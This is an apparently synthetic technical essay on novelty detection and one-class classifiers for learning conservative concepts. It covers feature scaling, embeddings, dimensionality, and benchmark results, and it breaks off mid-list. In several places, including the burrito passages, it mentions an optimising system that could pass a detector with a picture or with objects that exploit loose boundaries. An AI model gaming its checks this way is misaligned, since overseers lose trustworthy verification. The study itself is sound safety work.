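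Rescaling a feature can change what a distance-based detector counts as novel. Suppose a burrito contains 70 micrograms of botulinum toxin, about a lethal dose, and the weights of ordinary burritos differ by 20 grams. If we record both in grams, the toxin adds 0.00007 to one coordinate, which is too little for the detector to flag. If we record the toxin in micrograms instead, it adds 70, which is more than the ordinary variation in weight. Dividing each feature by its spread among the examples makes the units irrelevant, but it also assumes that one typical deviation matters equally in every feature.

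Changing units does not affect the isolation forest's results, but nonlinear transformations of a feature do. When the feature is measured in seconds, the new point at 9 seconds and the example at 1.0 second have the same expected path, 2.49 cuts. When it is converted to strokes per second, the expected path is 2.89 cuts for the new point and 2.07 for the example, so the forest rates the distant point as the more normal of the two. The extended forest uses sloping cuts, which make it much less sensitive to rotation but sensitive to units.

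The smallest box around the examples classifies points the same way after every change in the table except rotation, because it depends only on the order of the values in each feature. The choice of features still matters, since the box's guarantee holds only if the true concept is a box in those features.

### When the features leave something out

All these changes preserve information, but sometimes the features lack the information needed to detect an anomaly. Schölkopf and colleagues looked for odd or mislabelled images among the 2,007 digits in their test set. A clear 7 labelled "1" is an ordinary image, so a detector given only pixels can't find the mistake. They therefore added ten features to the 256 pixels, one for each possible label, and set ν to 5%. Most of the 20 images that the method ranked as most anomalous were atypical or mislabelled.

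Adding the labels also meant deciding how much they should count. If a 1 marks an image's label and the other nine label features are 0, the squared distance between two images that differ only in their label is 2, but it rises to 200 if the mark is a 10.

A detector whose only input is images must classify a safe burrito and a poisoned one the same way if they look alike, however many training examples it has. A system that makes things might not need to make a burrito at all, since a good enough picture in front of the camera would also pass the detector. Arbital therefore proposes defining the concept over the causes of an image rather than over the image itself.

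But a system doesn't observe causes directly. It infers them with a model of the world, and the quantities in that model become the new features. If the model has no variable for botulinum, the boundary cannot exclude it. Le Lan and Dinh note that even when the features are exactly the relevant properties, changing the scale of each one nonlinearly can still make the novelty ranking arbitrary.

### Features learned by a network

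Today, the features often come from a large neural network already trained on other data. The network turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which a detector takes as input. Researchers hope that objects people consider similar will have similar embeddings.

In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) tested this with a nearest-neighbour detector. In each test, the normal images shared one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, and images with any other value were anomalies. The table shows the results for DINO, a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, scored with the same ranking measure as before. The last column gives the score of a linear classifier that used the same embeddings but was also trained on labelled anomalies.

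| Attribute that made an image anomalous | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model of car | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Height from which we see the car | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| Identity of a face | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

The embeddings must contain information about expressions and beards, because the linear classifier found it. But the nearest-neighbour detector counts every difference between two faces, and most of those differences have nothing to do with beards. Reiss and colleagues conclude that a representation can be too rich, because the irrelevant features outweigh the relevant one. The next section examines this problem.

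Labelled anomalies would help any method, so the gap between the columns is not conclusive evidence for this. Reiss and colleagues ran a smaller, more direct test on medical records. They trained only on healthy patients and tried to detect diabetes, adding eight measurements one at a time, most relevant first. Accuracy rose up to the fourth measurement and then fell. On the images, however, pretrained networks generally did better than one that had learned its features from the normal images alone, so the richer features still helped.

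Training a network on labels improves novelty detection if the labels mark the kind of difference that should count as novel. In a harder test, where the normal images included several kinds of car and the task was to spot a new model, a pretrained network scored 0.879 without such labels. Training it on labels for the model of car raised the score to 0.968, while training it on labels for the direction the car faced lowered the score to 0.671.

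More recent results are just as uneven. Kim and colleagues ran a density model on ten sets of image and text embeddings, and it beat six other deep detectors on nine of them. Its scores ranged from 0.953 on CIFAR-10 to 0.501 on film reviews, which is no better than guessing. It scored 0.910 on pictures of industrial products and 0.584 on house numbers. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the embeddings of a network trained to classify small photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it scored 0.869 at detecting images from CIFAR-100, a similar set that shows other kinds of object. When the two sets were swapped, it scored 0.731. They consider these results as good as those of the best current methods, and take them as evidence that the well-known failures of density models come from working with raw pixels.

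Features from a pretrained network arguably solve most of the problem. When the network separates the relevant kinds of object, even a very simple detector is nearly perfect, as it was for cars and faces. Pretraining also supplies knowledge that positive examples cannot. Five examples of burritos are not enough to show which differences between foods matter, but a network trained on millions of other objects may have learned some of them.

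In the opposite case, the features come from a trained network and nobody has examined them. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that scaling up pretrained models will not be enough, because no single representation can suit every task. The ideal representation for a task contains the attribute that makes an object anomalous and as little else as possible, but nobody has specified that attribute in advance. A detector that uses features from an object-recognition network will tend to flag a new kind of object, but it may well miss a defect within a familiar one.

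The first case seems stronger for sorting photographs of cars, and the second for a system that makes burritos. As with Deep SVDD, a region that is tight in the learned space may accept objects that are nothing like the examples, and a search for the cheapest acceptable burrito could well find such an object.

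## How many examples are needed as the number of features grows

More features give a detector more ways to detect an anomaly, but they also spread the examples more thinly. People call the resulting difficulties the *curse of dimensionality*. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, object that the phrase lumps separate problems together. The main problems for drawing a tight boundary are that densities become hard to estimate, distances become nearly equal, and regions that look tight can be almost entirely empty.

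### Estimating the density

A kernel density estimate has two sources of error. The hump over each example blurs the density, and chance affects how many examples fall near a given point. If the density is twice differentiable with bounded second derivatives, the blur is proportional to $h^2$, where $h$ is the bandwidth. The chance error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$, because about $nh^d$ examples fall near the point.

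To halve the total error, we have to halve both parts. Halving the blur means dividing *h* by $\sqrt2$, which shrinks the volume around the point by a factor of $2^{d/2}$. Halving the chance error means having four times as many examples in that smaller volume. The sample must therefore grow by a factor of

$$4\cdot 2^{d/2}=2^{(4+d)/2},$$

which is the same as saying that the error shrinks as $n^{-2/(4+d)}$. Carnegie Mellon University's *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes, states that no estimator can achieve a better rate for all densities this smooth, so the problem isn't specific to kernels.

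| Features | Extra data needed to halve the error | Examples needed to match 100 with one feature | Silverman's sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 times | 100 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 times | 251 | 19 |
| 5 | 23 times | 3,981 | 768 |
| 8 | 64 times | 63,096 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 128 times | 398,107 | 842,000 |
| 20 | 4,096 times | 4 billion | not given |

The calculation behind the third column comes from *The curse of dimensionality*, another set of course notes, and ignores how the constants change with *d*. The last column comes from a table in Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation. It gives the sample size needed to estimate a standard normal density at its peak, using the best bandwidth, with a typical error of about 32%. With ten features, the density at the edge of the smallest region containing 95% of the probability is about 9,400 times lower than at the peak. A one-class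 classifier has to be accurate at that edge, where examples are much sparser.

Errors in the density estimate cause errors in the accepted region. Rigollet and Vert prove that if the density error near the level is φ, the symmetric difference between the estimated and true regions has volume at most about $\varphi^\gamma$, up to a logarithmic factor. When the density crosses the level steadily, γ is 1, so the factors in the second column also apply to this bound. Scott and Nowak's rate for regions built from cells is worse. Halving the error takes about $2^d$ times as much data with $d$ features, or roughly 1,000 times as much with ten.

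These figures apply to the hardest densities of a given smoothness. Real data can be much easier. For example, plain density had the best average score in Kim and colleagues' tests on 47 data sets. Ranking a few anomalies below most normal points also takes far less accuracy than locating a boundary.

### When all distances are nearly equal

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid estimating a density, but they need some examples to be clearly nearer than others. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that this can fail. Let *D* be the distance from a new point to a random example, and let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances to the nearest and furthest of *n* examples. If, for some constant *p* above zero,

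$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{D^p}{E[D^p]}\right)=0,$$

then for every ε above zero, the probability that $D_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)D_{\min}$ converges to 1. The theorem assumes that *n* stays fixed, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the new point is independent of them.

The condition holds when the features are independent and identically distributed, with finite moments. The squared distance is then a sum of *d* independent terms, so its mean grows as *d* but its standard deviation only as $\sqrt d$. For features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 118% of the mean with one feature, 37% with ten and 12% with 100.

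Beyer and colleagues simulated a million such examples. With one feature, the furthest example was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten features it was about ten times as far, and with 20 only four times. They got almost the same results when every feature was correlated with all the others, so the features do not need to be independent. They also tested about 13,500 real images, each described by 64 colour features. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images were within three times the distance of the nearest one.

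The condition fails when a few sources of variation drive all the features. Beyer and colleagues described points on a flat plane with 100 features, and the points still behaved like two-feature data. Durrant and Kabán prove the converse theorem in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, showing that distances keep some contrast if their relative variance does not vanish. They apply it to models in which hidden factors generate the measured features. Distances also keep their contrast if the examples form tight clusters and the new point belongs to one of them. A new point that belongs to none may be about equally far from all the clusters.

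The practical problem with a union of balls is choosing the radius. With 1,000 examples and 100 independent standard normal features, a radius of 10 rejects almost every new instance, while a radius of 13 accepts almost every one. Increasing the radius from 10 to 13 multiplies the volume of each ball by 250 billion.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

Anomalies can still stand out when distances are nearly equal. In *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2012), a tutorial that accompanies their survey, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel argue that concentration is not the main problem. They placed an outlier two standard deviations from the mean in every feature, and it stood out more as they added features. With one feature, about 5% of normal instances are at least that extreme. With ten, the outlier's squared distance from the centre is 40, compared with an average of 10 for normal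 instances, and only about 1 normal instance in 59,000 is at least as far out.

Irrelevant features, by contrast, make outliers harder to detect. When Zimek and colleagues kept the total at 100 features and let the outlier deviate in only a few, ordinary variation in the rest masked it. A poison is likely to be this kind of anomaly, since it may change only one measurement.

Suppose the features of safe burritos are independent and standard normal. The smallest region containing 95% of safe burritos is then a ball. Another rule sets the same limit on each feature separately, chosen so that 95% of safe burritos pass every limit. The table shows how many standard deviations a single feature must be from its mean before each rule rejects the burrito.

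| Features | Ball rejects half of such burritos at | Separate limits reject all of them beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 5.10 | 3.47 |
| 1,000 | 8.74 | 4.05 |

The separate limits must also widen as features are added. Zimek and colleagues calculate that a normal instance stays within three standard deviations on every feature 97% of the time with 10 features, but only 7% of the time with 1,000. Even so, the limits widen much more slowly than the ball's tolerance for a single bad feature.

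### Empty corners

The separate limits form a cube, and by volume the cube is far looser than the ball. A ball of radius *r* in *d* dimensions has volume

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}r^d}{\Gamma(d/2+1)},$$

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. A disc fills 78.5% of the square that encloses it, and a ball fills 52.4% of its cube in three dimensions. The share falls to 16.4% in five dimensions, 0.25% in ten and 0.0000025% in twenty. The rest of the cube is in its corners. In ten dimensions there are 1,024 of them, each 3.2 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face.

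If the instances fill a ball in ten dimensions, the smallest box around that ball fits exactly along every axis, yet 99.75% of it is empty. Plotting the features two at a time would not show this, because the points fill most of a square in every plot. Conversely, if the instances fill a ten-dimensional cube, the smallest sphere around it has 249 times the cube's volume.

With 100 features, the cube in the burrito example is better than the ball at catching a single bad feature, but it has about $10^{19}$ times the volume. The cube accepts a burrito that is 3.4 standard deviations from average in all 100 features, which the ball would reject. Requiring a new burrito to pass both tests guards against both a single bad feature and many unusual features together. Each test rejects 5% of safe burritos, so together they reject at most 10%.

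### Data with few independent directions

The most favourable case is data with a low *intrinsic dimension*, meaning that they vary in only a few independent directions around any point. If 100 measurements of a burrito depend only on its size and cooking time, the instances lie on a two-dimensional surface. Covering that surface with balls of half the radius takes about four times as many examples, compared with about $2^{100}$ times as many if the instances filled all 100 dimensions.

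This suits a conservative concept well. The balls extend only one radius from the surface in the 98 directions in which safe burritos never vary, so they reject any burrito that poison moves further than that.

But ordinary volume is no longer a useful measure. In an example from Carnegie Mellon's notes, the instances lie on a circle in the plane. The circle has no area, so the density on it is effectively infinite, and least-squares cross-validation gives a bandwidth of zero. Every region that covers only the surface, or part of it, has zero volume, so minimising volume does not distinguish between them.

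Real data may not have a low intrinsic dimension. Beyer and colleagues tried to measure it for two real data sets and failed, because splitting each feature just once already left most points alone in their cells. They concluded that the data were probably high-dimensional.

### Settling for less

Another option, suggested in Carnegie Mellon University's notes, is to fix the bandwidth $h$ and estimate the blurred density instead of the true one. The error then shrinks as $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for any number of features $d$, although the constant in the bound still depends on $h^d$. The blur does not shrink as examples are added. For standard normal features and a bandwidth of 0.5, it widens each feature's distribution by only 12%, but this triples the volume of the 95% region with ten features and multiplies it by 70,000 with 100.

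The notes also suggest treating the features as independent, which turns one *d*-dimensional problem into *d* one-dimensional ones. This produces the same kind of ghost clusters as the isolation forest, because the product of the separate densities is high wherever every feature has a common value. A *forest* density estimate, which models selected pairs of features jointly, would remove these clusters but could still accept strange combinations of three features.

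Restricting the shape of the region has a similar effect. The number of examples needed to learn a box grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and Berthet and Einmahl's rate for convex regions is the same in every dimension. But a learner that draws a box around a ball-shaped concept with ten features ends up with a region about 400 times the concept's volume, however many examples it has.

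### Working in fewer dimensions

Subspace methods keep only some of the features, or some directions in the feature space. Sohrab, Raitoharju and colleagues (2018), in *Subspace Support Vector Data Description*, learn the directions together with the sphere:

1. Start with a random projection to a few dimensions.
2. Find the smallest sphere around the projected examples, with slack.
3. Adjust the projection to make the examples more compact, and repeat.

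This favours directions in which the positive examples vary little, which is sensible for a conservative concept. A botulinum level that is zero in every example would be an ideal direction to keep, although methods that keep the directions of greatest variation would drop it. But the accepted region is a cylinder in the original space, with no limit in any direction that the projection discards.

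Sohrab and colleagues compared methods by their *F1 score*, which combines the share of true instances accepted with the share of accepted objects that are true instances. The biggest gains were on data with few features. On a five-feature data set about students' knowledge, the score rose from 0.634 to as much as 0.960. On the 64-feature pump data, the linear version improved only from 0.846 to 0.857, and on 60-feature sonar data the best version scored 0.633, against 0.625 for the ordinary sphere. They also used the F1 score to choose their settings, which requires labelled negatives.

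A detector could instead search many subspaces and reject an object that looks odd in any of them. Zimek and colleagues point out that *d* features have $2^d$ subsets, and that with enough subsets, any object will look odd in at least one. They advise choosing a few subspaces before seeing the object. The resulting errors are false rejections, which are the more tolerable kind for a conservative concept because we can measure how many there are using fresh positive examples.

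Random projections can preserve all the distances among *n* points to within a factor of 1 + ε, using a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n/\varepsilon^2$. This makes neighbours faster to find, but distances that were nearly equal before the projection stay nearly equal.

### What nearest-neighbour detectors can guarantee

Gu and Akoglu's theory covers a family of scores,

$$\hat d(x)=\left(\frac1k\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}\|x_i-x\|^q\right)^{1/q},$$

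where $N_k(x)$ contains the *k* nearest examples. With *q* = 1 the score is the average distance to them, and as *q* grows without limit it becomes the distance to the *k*th. Their main assumptions are:

- A share ε of the data are anomalies, which occur in a separate region from the normal points, and the normal region is closed and bounded.
- For almost every point, the probability within a given distance keeps rising at a definite rate around the *k*th-neighbour distance.
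- A ball of radius *r* around a normal point *x* holds at least $a(x)r^b$ of the normal probability, up to a maximum of 1. The exponent *b* acts as the intrinsic dimension.

They compare each score with the value it would have if the distribution were known exactly. Let *m* = *k*/*n*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times $\beta_n(\beta_n+\sqrt m)$ for every point in the space at once, where

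$$\beta_n=\sqrt{\frac4n\left((d+1)\log 2n+\log\frac8\delta\right)}.$$

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, $\beta_n$ is 0.21 for ten features and 0.63 for 100. For the training points alone, a similar bound holds with 0.098 in place of $\beta_n$, whatever the number of features. A system that classifies new objects needs the bound with $\beta_n$, but a sample that grows slightly faster than the number of features is enough even for that bound.

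This seems to escape the curse, but an accurate score may still fail to separate anomalies from normal points. Let η be the gap between the normal region and the anomalies, and let *t* be an allowance for estimation error. For the *k*th-neighbour score, the separation guarantee covers the normal points where

$$a(x)\ge\frac{m}{1-\varepsilon}\,(\eta-t)^{-b}.$$

In effect, a ball of radius η − *t* around *x* must contain at least a share *m* of the data. The dimension is now in the exponent. Suppose that normal points are spread evenly over a cube with edges of length 1, the data contain no anomalies, and estimation error is negligible. If *k* is 3% of the sample, as in some of Gu and Akoglu's experiments, the gap must be at least 0.015 with one feature, 0.10 with two, 0.64 with ten and 1.0 with twenty. With twenty features, the guarantee therefore covers only anomalies more than one edge length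 away from the cube.

The required gap shrinks slowly as *k* decreases. With ten features, it is still 0.46 when *k* is 0.1% of the sample. The share *m* must also exceed ε, because otherwise anomalies in a tight group could be one another's neighbours.

Gu and Akoglu also compared detectors on six data sets with many features. The table uses the same ranking measure as before, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

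| Data set | Features | Isolation forest | Average distance to *k* neighbours | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gisette | 4,970 | 0.502 | 0.570 | 0.675 |
| Isolet | 617 | 0.549 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Letter | 617 | 0.560 | 0.716 | 0.785 |
| Madelon | 500 | 0.533 | 0.561 | 0.545 |
| Ionosphere | 33 | 0.927 | 0.983 | 0.945 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0.953 | 0.978 | 0.810 |

The isolation forest did little better than guessing on the four largest sets. Gu and Akoglu attribute this to the many features that its random cuts never use. A standard forest makes at most 800 comparisons per point, so it can use at most 800 of Gisette's 4,970 features to score a point. The nearest-neighbour scores did better but were still poor on Gisette and Madelon. Six data sets are too few to show that the number of features caused the difference, since the sets differ in many other ways.

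### Do support vector methods escape?

Schölkopf and colleagues' error bound for the one-class support vector machine does not contain the number of features. However, the bound limits only false rejection, not the volume of the accepted region. The same is true of the conformal guarantee, which also holds in any dimension.

When there are many features and few examples, a sphere fitted to the examples can need a vastly larger volume to accept new instances. Suppose we have five burritos, each with 5,000 independent standard normal features. The centre of the smallest sphere around them is close to their average, and its squared radius is about 4,000. The squared distance from that centre to a new burrito from the same distribution is about 6,000, with a standard deviation of about 120, so the sphere rejects almost all new burritos. To accept about half of them, we would have to increase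 the radius by 22%, which multiplies the volume by about $10^{440}$.

With more examples, the outcome depends on the kernel. A plain sphere has only *d* + 1 numbers to estimate, so it can be learned from a moderate sample, but it fits very loosely if the concept isn't round. With a Gaussian kernel that narrows as data accumulate, the method can fit any shape. Vert and Vert showed that its score then converges to a capped density, so it is subject to Rigollet and Vert's lower bounds, which apply to every method of estimating a level set. For the least smooth densities in their analysis that still cross the level steadily (β = γ = 1), halving the error with ten features takes about 4,000 times as many examples.

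Schölkopf and colleagues still got useful results on digit images with 256 pixels, presumably because handwritten zeros vary in far fewer than 256 independent ways.

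## What benchmark comparisons show, and what they do not measure

Gu and Akoglu compared detectors on six data sets, which is too few to rank them. Other researchers have used between ten and several thousand. Their results show fairly well which methods distinguish anomalies from normal points well, but show very little about how tight a boundary each method draws.

Most comparisons use the ranking measure from the earlier sections, usually called the *area under the ROC curve*, with ties counting as half. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of anomalies rejected against the share of normal points rejected at every possible threshold. Some comparisons instead use *average precision*, which depends mostly on the points with the most anomalous scores.

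### Rankings on unlabelled mixtures

Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, built 25,685 benchmarks from 19 real data sets. They varied how common the anomalies were, how hard they were to identify, how tightly they clustered, and how many irrelevant features the data contained. Each of eight detectors ranked the points in an unlabelled mixture of normal points and anomalies. On 41% of the benchmarks, no detector clearly beat a random ordering, so the averages exclude those benchmarks.

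The isolation forest came first largely because irrelevant features were added to the data. When none were added, a robust version of kernel density estimation led with an average equivalent to an area of 0.81, against 0.79 for the forest. When enough were added to double the average distance between points, the forest fell to 0.69 and the kernel density to 0.63. This seems to contradict Gu and Akoglu, who blamed the forest's poor results on the many features it left unused, but their largest data set had 4,970 features, while none of the 19 original data sets here had more than 200.

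*Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2023) summarises two studies from 2016. Campos and colleagues compared 12 neighbour-based methods and found the local outlier factor significantly better than several others. Goldstein and Uchida compared 19 methods on ten data sets. They recommended nearest-neighbour distance for *global* anomalies, which lie where data are sparse overall, and the local outlier factor for *local* anomalies, which lie where data are sparse only compared with a nearby cluster.

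Bouman and colleagues ran 32 methods on 52 data sets, averaging each method's results over a range of sensible settings. They dropped three data sets on which almost no method worked. They call 12 of the remaining 49 local and 37 global.

| Detector | Emmott and colleagues | Bouman and colleagues, all | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | not tested | 0.773 | 0.62 | 0.824 |
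| Average distance to *k* neighbours | not tested | 0.766 | 0.740 | 0.774 |
| Isolation forest | 0.75 | 0.764 | 0.61 | 0.814 |
| Kernel density | 0.72 (robust version) | 0.748 | 0.693 | 0.766 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.64 | 0.723 | 0.54 | 0.781 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.72 | 0.630 | 0.713 | 0.603 |

The local outlier factor ranks near the bottom overall but near the top on the local data sets. Bouman and colleagues recommend nearest neighbours for local problems and the extended forest for global ones. But they sorted the data sets by which detectors did well on them, so some of the contrast between the last two columns results from that sorting. A user with only positive examples also cannot tell which kind of anomaly to expect.

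The support vector machine's results depend heavily on its settings. Bouman and colleagues set ν between 0.5 and 0.9 and the kernel width to the square root of the number of features. With 25 features, each scaled to an interquartile range of 1, the width is 5, which is probably too wide to follow separate clusters. Emmott and colleagues used a ν of 0.03, chose the width by a published rule, and got worse results. They concluded that the method is hard to set up and that this is itself a reason not to recommend it. Their forest had an advantage because they raised its subsample size from the usual 256 to 2,048 after finding that this worked best.

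### Small gaps and a large spread

The first four methods in the table are within 0.025 of one another on average, but they can differ enormously on a single data set. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, tested 14 unsupervised methods with default settings on 57 data sets, a collection that became the standard benchmark. They found no method statistically better than all the others. Four of the data sets show why an average hides so much:

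| Data set | *k*th nearest neighbour | Isolation forest | One-class support vector machine | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Steel plate faults | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Lymphography | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Web traffic (http) | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The nearest-neighbour score of 0.03 means the detector ranked almost every attack as more normal than almost all the ordinary traffic. The likely cause is duplication, because an anomaly with several exact copies in the training data has near neighbours and so looks normal. The web data contain 2,211 anomalies, but only 72 remained after Bouman and colleagues removed duplicates. When Han and colleagues repeated anomalies six times in other data sets, the median unsupervised method's score fell by 16%.

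Emmott and colleagues measured how much the choice of detector matters compared with the choice of data. A regression on the source data set, the detector and the four properties they varied explained 50% of the variation in results. Leaving out the detector reduced this to 45%, and leaving out the source data set reduced it to 26%. They also showed that a comparison is easy to rig by selecting only four of their 19 sources, which let them make the robust kernel density estimator score highest on area under the curve and a projection method called LODA score highest on average precision.

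### Rankings with clean training data

All these comparisons include unlabelled anomalies in the training data. A conservative concept usually starts from examples that someone has checked, so results from training on normal points alone are more relevant. The methods rank differently in those results.

*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind, covering 14 detectors on 2,446 data sets. Each detector trains on half of the normal points and ranks the other half together with all the anomalies. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 detectors in the same way on the 57 data sets from *ADBench*. The table gives each detector's average rank. An average of 1 would mean that the detector came first on every data set.

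| Detector | 57 data sets, rank out of 12 | 2,446 data sets, rank out of 14 | Share of pairwise contests won on the 2,446 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer (pretrained) | 4.02 | 4.84 | 69% |
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | not tested | 4.88 | 68% |
| TabPFN-OD (pretrained) | 4.74 | 5.22 | 66% |
| Average squared distance to *k* neighbours | 5.12 | 6.12 | 59% |
| Local outlier factor | 6.04 | 6.20 | 58% |
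| Distance to *k*th neighbour | 5.05 | 6.68 | 55% |
| One-class support vector machine | not tested | 8.15 | 44% |
| Isolation forest | 8.46 | 9.56 | 34% |

The first column of ranks uses the area under the ROC curve and the second uses average precision. On both, the isolation forest drops well below the neighbour-based methods. Some of this may come from the choice of data sets and scores. But there is also a reason to expect it, discussed in the earlier section on isolation forests: a forest isolates an anomaly much more easily when that anomaly is in its training data. Neighbour methods benefit when the training data contains no anomalies, because anomalies can act as one another's neighbours.

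Neither study tested a plain kernel density, which places a hump over each example. The most similar method they tested was an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, which adds up a few large humps instead. The ensemble did about as well as the best pretrained detector but was much slower.

Even in this comparison, a typical detector's rank varies by three or four places from one data set to the next, and the top detector still loses about three contests in ten.

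A method's settings also affect its rank. *MacrOData* averages the older methods' results over many settings, because a user without labelled anomalies has no reliable way to pick the best one. It also cites an earlier comparison on the *ADBench* data in which the *k*th-neighbour method had an average rank of 9.0 with the recommended value, *k* = 5, and 11.1 when averaged over several values of *k*. Neural networks trained separately on each data set were the most sensitive to their settings, and most did worse than the simpler methods.

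### Detectors trained before they see the data

OutFormer is a neural network trained to detect anomalies on about 1.5 million fully labelled synthetic data sets. For a new task, it takes the positive examples as input and scores new points with no fitting and no settings to choose. TabPFN-OD adapts a network pretrained for ordinary prediction. It predicts each feature of a point from the others and treats large errors as signs of an anomaly.

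The same research group created OutFormer and *MacrOData*, and 800 of the 2,446 data sets in *MacrOData* come from the same synthetic families as OutFormer's training data. *From Zero to Hero* also compared detectors on about 1,500 real data sets. OutFormer was level with nearest neighbours on the area under the ROC curve, with average ranks of 5.06 and 5.04, and significantly ahead of every other method on average precision. The pretrained detectors' advantage on real data therefore seems genuine, but it depends on which metric is used.

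OutFormer needs no negative examples from the user because its designers trained it on artificial ones. Some of these come from a distribution with an inflated spread, and others break the usual relationships between features. Training on them in effect builds in an assumption about *Q*, the distribution of non-instances. Steinwart and colleagues made a simpler assumption of this kind when they trained a classifier against uniform background points.

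The choice of synthetic anomalies strongly affects how well a detector performs. Ding, Wen and colleagues trained an earlier network, FoMo-0D, only on anomalies that broke the dependence between features. It scored 0.994 on new data sets with anomalies of that kind, but 0.748 on anomalies with an inflated spread. Someone who wants a conservative concept therefore needs to know whether the synthetic anomalies included anything like the objects their system might produce.

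Real negative examples still help more. On both collections of real data in *MacrOData*, an ordinary random forest trained on labelled anomalies consistently beat OutFormer. Han and colleagues found that most semi-supervised methods, which learn from a few labels and many unlabelled points, beat the best unsupervised method when 1% of the anomalies were labelled. Most fully supervised methods needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to do so.

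### Where the test anomalies come from

Few benchmarks contain anomalies that were originally labeled as anomalies. Researchers usually take a classification data set, treat one class as normal, and use a sample of the others as anomalies. Emmott and colleagues usually took the smaller of two classes as the anomalies. If there were more than two classes, they first merged them into two groups that were as hard as possible to tell apart. If the target was a number, such as the strength of concrete, they split the data points at its median.

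Which class counts as normal can be fairly arbitrary. On two of Bouman and colleagues' data sets, detectors did worse than guessing because the more varied class was labeled "normal", so the researchers swapped the labels.

*MacrOData* contains three collections:

- **Recorded faults.** The researchers searched a library of 627 million tables for columns with values such as "fraud", "failure" or "defect". They inspected 2,907 candidates by hand and kept 790.
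- **Other classes.** In 856 data sets, the largest class is normal and a sample of the rest are anomalies.
- **Synthetic anomalies.** The other 800 data sets are artificial.

The researchers dropped any data set from the two real collections in which a classifier trained on labels could not separate the anomalies from the normal examples. This makes sense for comparing detectors, but it excludes cases like the poisoned burrito that looks exactly like a safe one.

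Han and colleagues also made artificial anomalies of known types. For global anomalies, they drew points uniformly from a box slightly larger than the range of the data, which is close to Tax's assumption about non-instances. The *k*th-neighbour method was best on these global anomalies, and the local outlier factor was best on local ones. When the anomalies formed a distant cluster, the one-class support vector machine was the best unsupervised method. Each method does well when the anomalies match its assumptions.

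Bouman and colleagues distinguish *enclosed* anomalies, which have normal data all around them, from *peripheral* ones, which have at least one feature outside the normal range. They note that very little is known about which types the common benchmarks contain, but there is some evidence that many are easy, peripheral ones. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that only counts how many of a point's features are below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. Trained on normal points from *ADBench*, the rule ranked second of five methods, slightly ahead of the one-class support vector machine and two neural networks, though the differences were not statistically significant. The rule cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points. In the six-point example, it accepts everything from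 1.05 to 4.35, including the gap.

In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues similarly infer that many *ADBench* anomalies resemble random noise added to every feature at once. They base this on the leading *ADBench* method of 2024, which used ideas from diffusion models but whose best version ranks points exactly as the average squared distance to *k* neighbours does. Nearly half of the *ADBench* data sets also have fewer than 20 features.

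### A perfect score with the gap accepted

The area under the ROC curve can only penalise a detector for regions that contain test anomalies. For example, suppose that true instances are spread evenly over 1.0 to 1.4 and 4.0 to 4.4, and that three detectors train on the six examples. The first measures distance to the nearest example, the second is an isolation forest, and the third measures distance from the mean, which is 2.7.

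Suppose the test anomalies are −3, 0, 6 and 9. Every instance is within 1.7 of the mean and every anomaly is at least 2.7 away, so the third detector ranks them perfectly and its area is 1. Yet it rates 2.7, the middle of the gap, as the most normal point, so any threshold that accepts an instance also accepts 2.7. Its area would fall to 0 if all the test anomalies were at 2.7, but only to 0.99 if one in a hundred were there, and few people would notice the problem.

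Emmott and colleagues ran this detector on their whole benchmark collection as a trivial baseline. The isolation forest's area under the curve was on average only about 11% higher than the baseline's, and the one-class support vector machine's was about 10% lower.

The area also does not depend on the threshold. The isolation forest ranks the four outer anomalies perfectly too, because its expected path lengths are shorter for them than for almost any instance. But if a user sets the threshold to accept all six examples, the forest accepts every number on the line. The false bands and ghost clusters that such forests produce in two dimensions do not lower the area either, unless a test anomaly lands in one.

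Average precision has the same limitations, since it also depends only on how the detector orders the test points. The large comparisons report these scores, so their results don't show how much space a detector accepts.

### Measuring tightness without anomalies

A *mass-volume curve* measures that space directly. Let *s* be a score that is higher for more normal points, and let $t_\alpha$ be the threshold at which the detector accepts a share α of true instances. The curve is

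$$\mathrm{MV}_s(\alpha)=\mu\{x : s(x)\ge t_\alpha\},$$

the volume of the accepted region at each α. A lower curve means a tighter detector. We can estimate it without any anomalies:

1. Set aside some positive examples that played no part in training.
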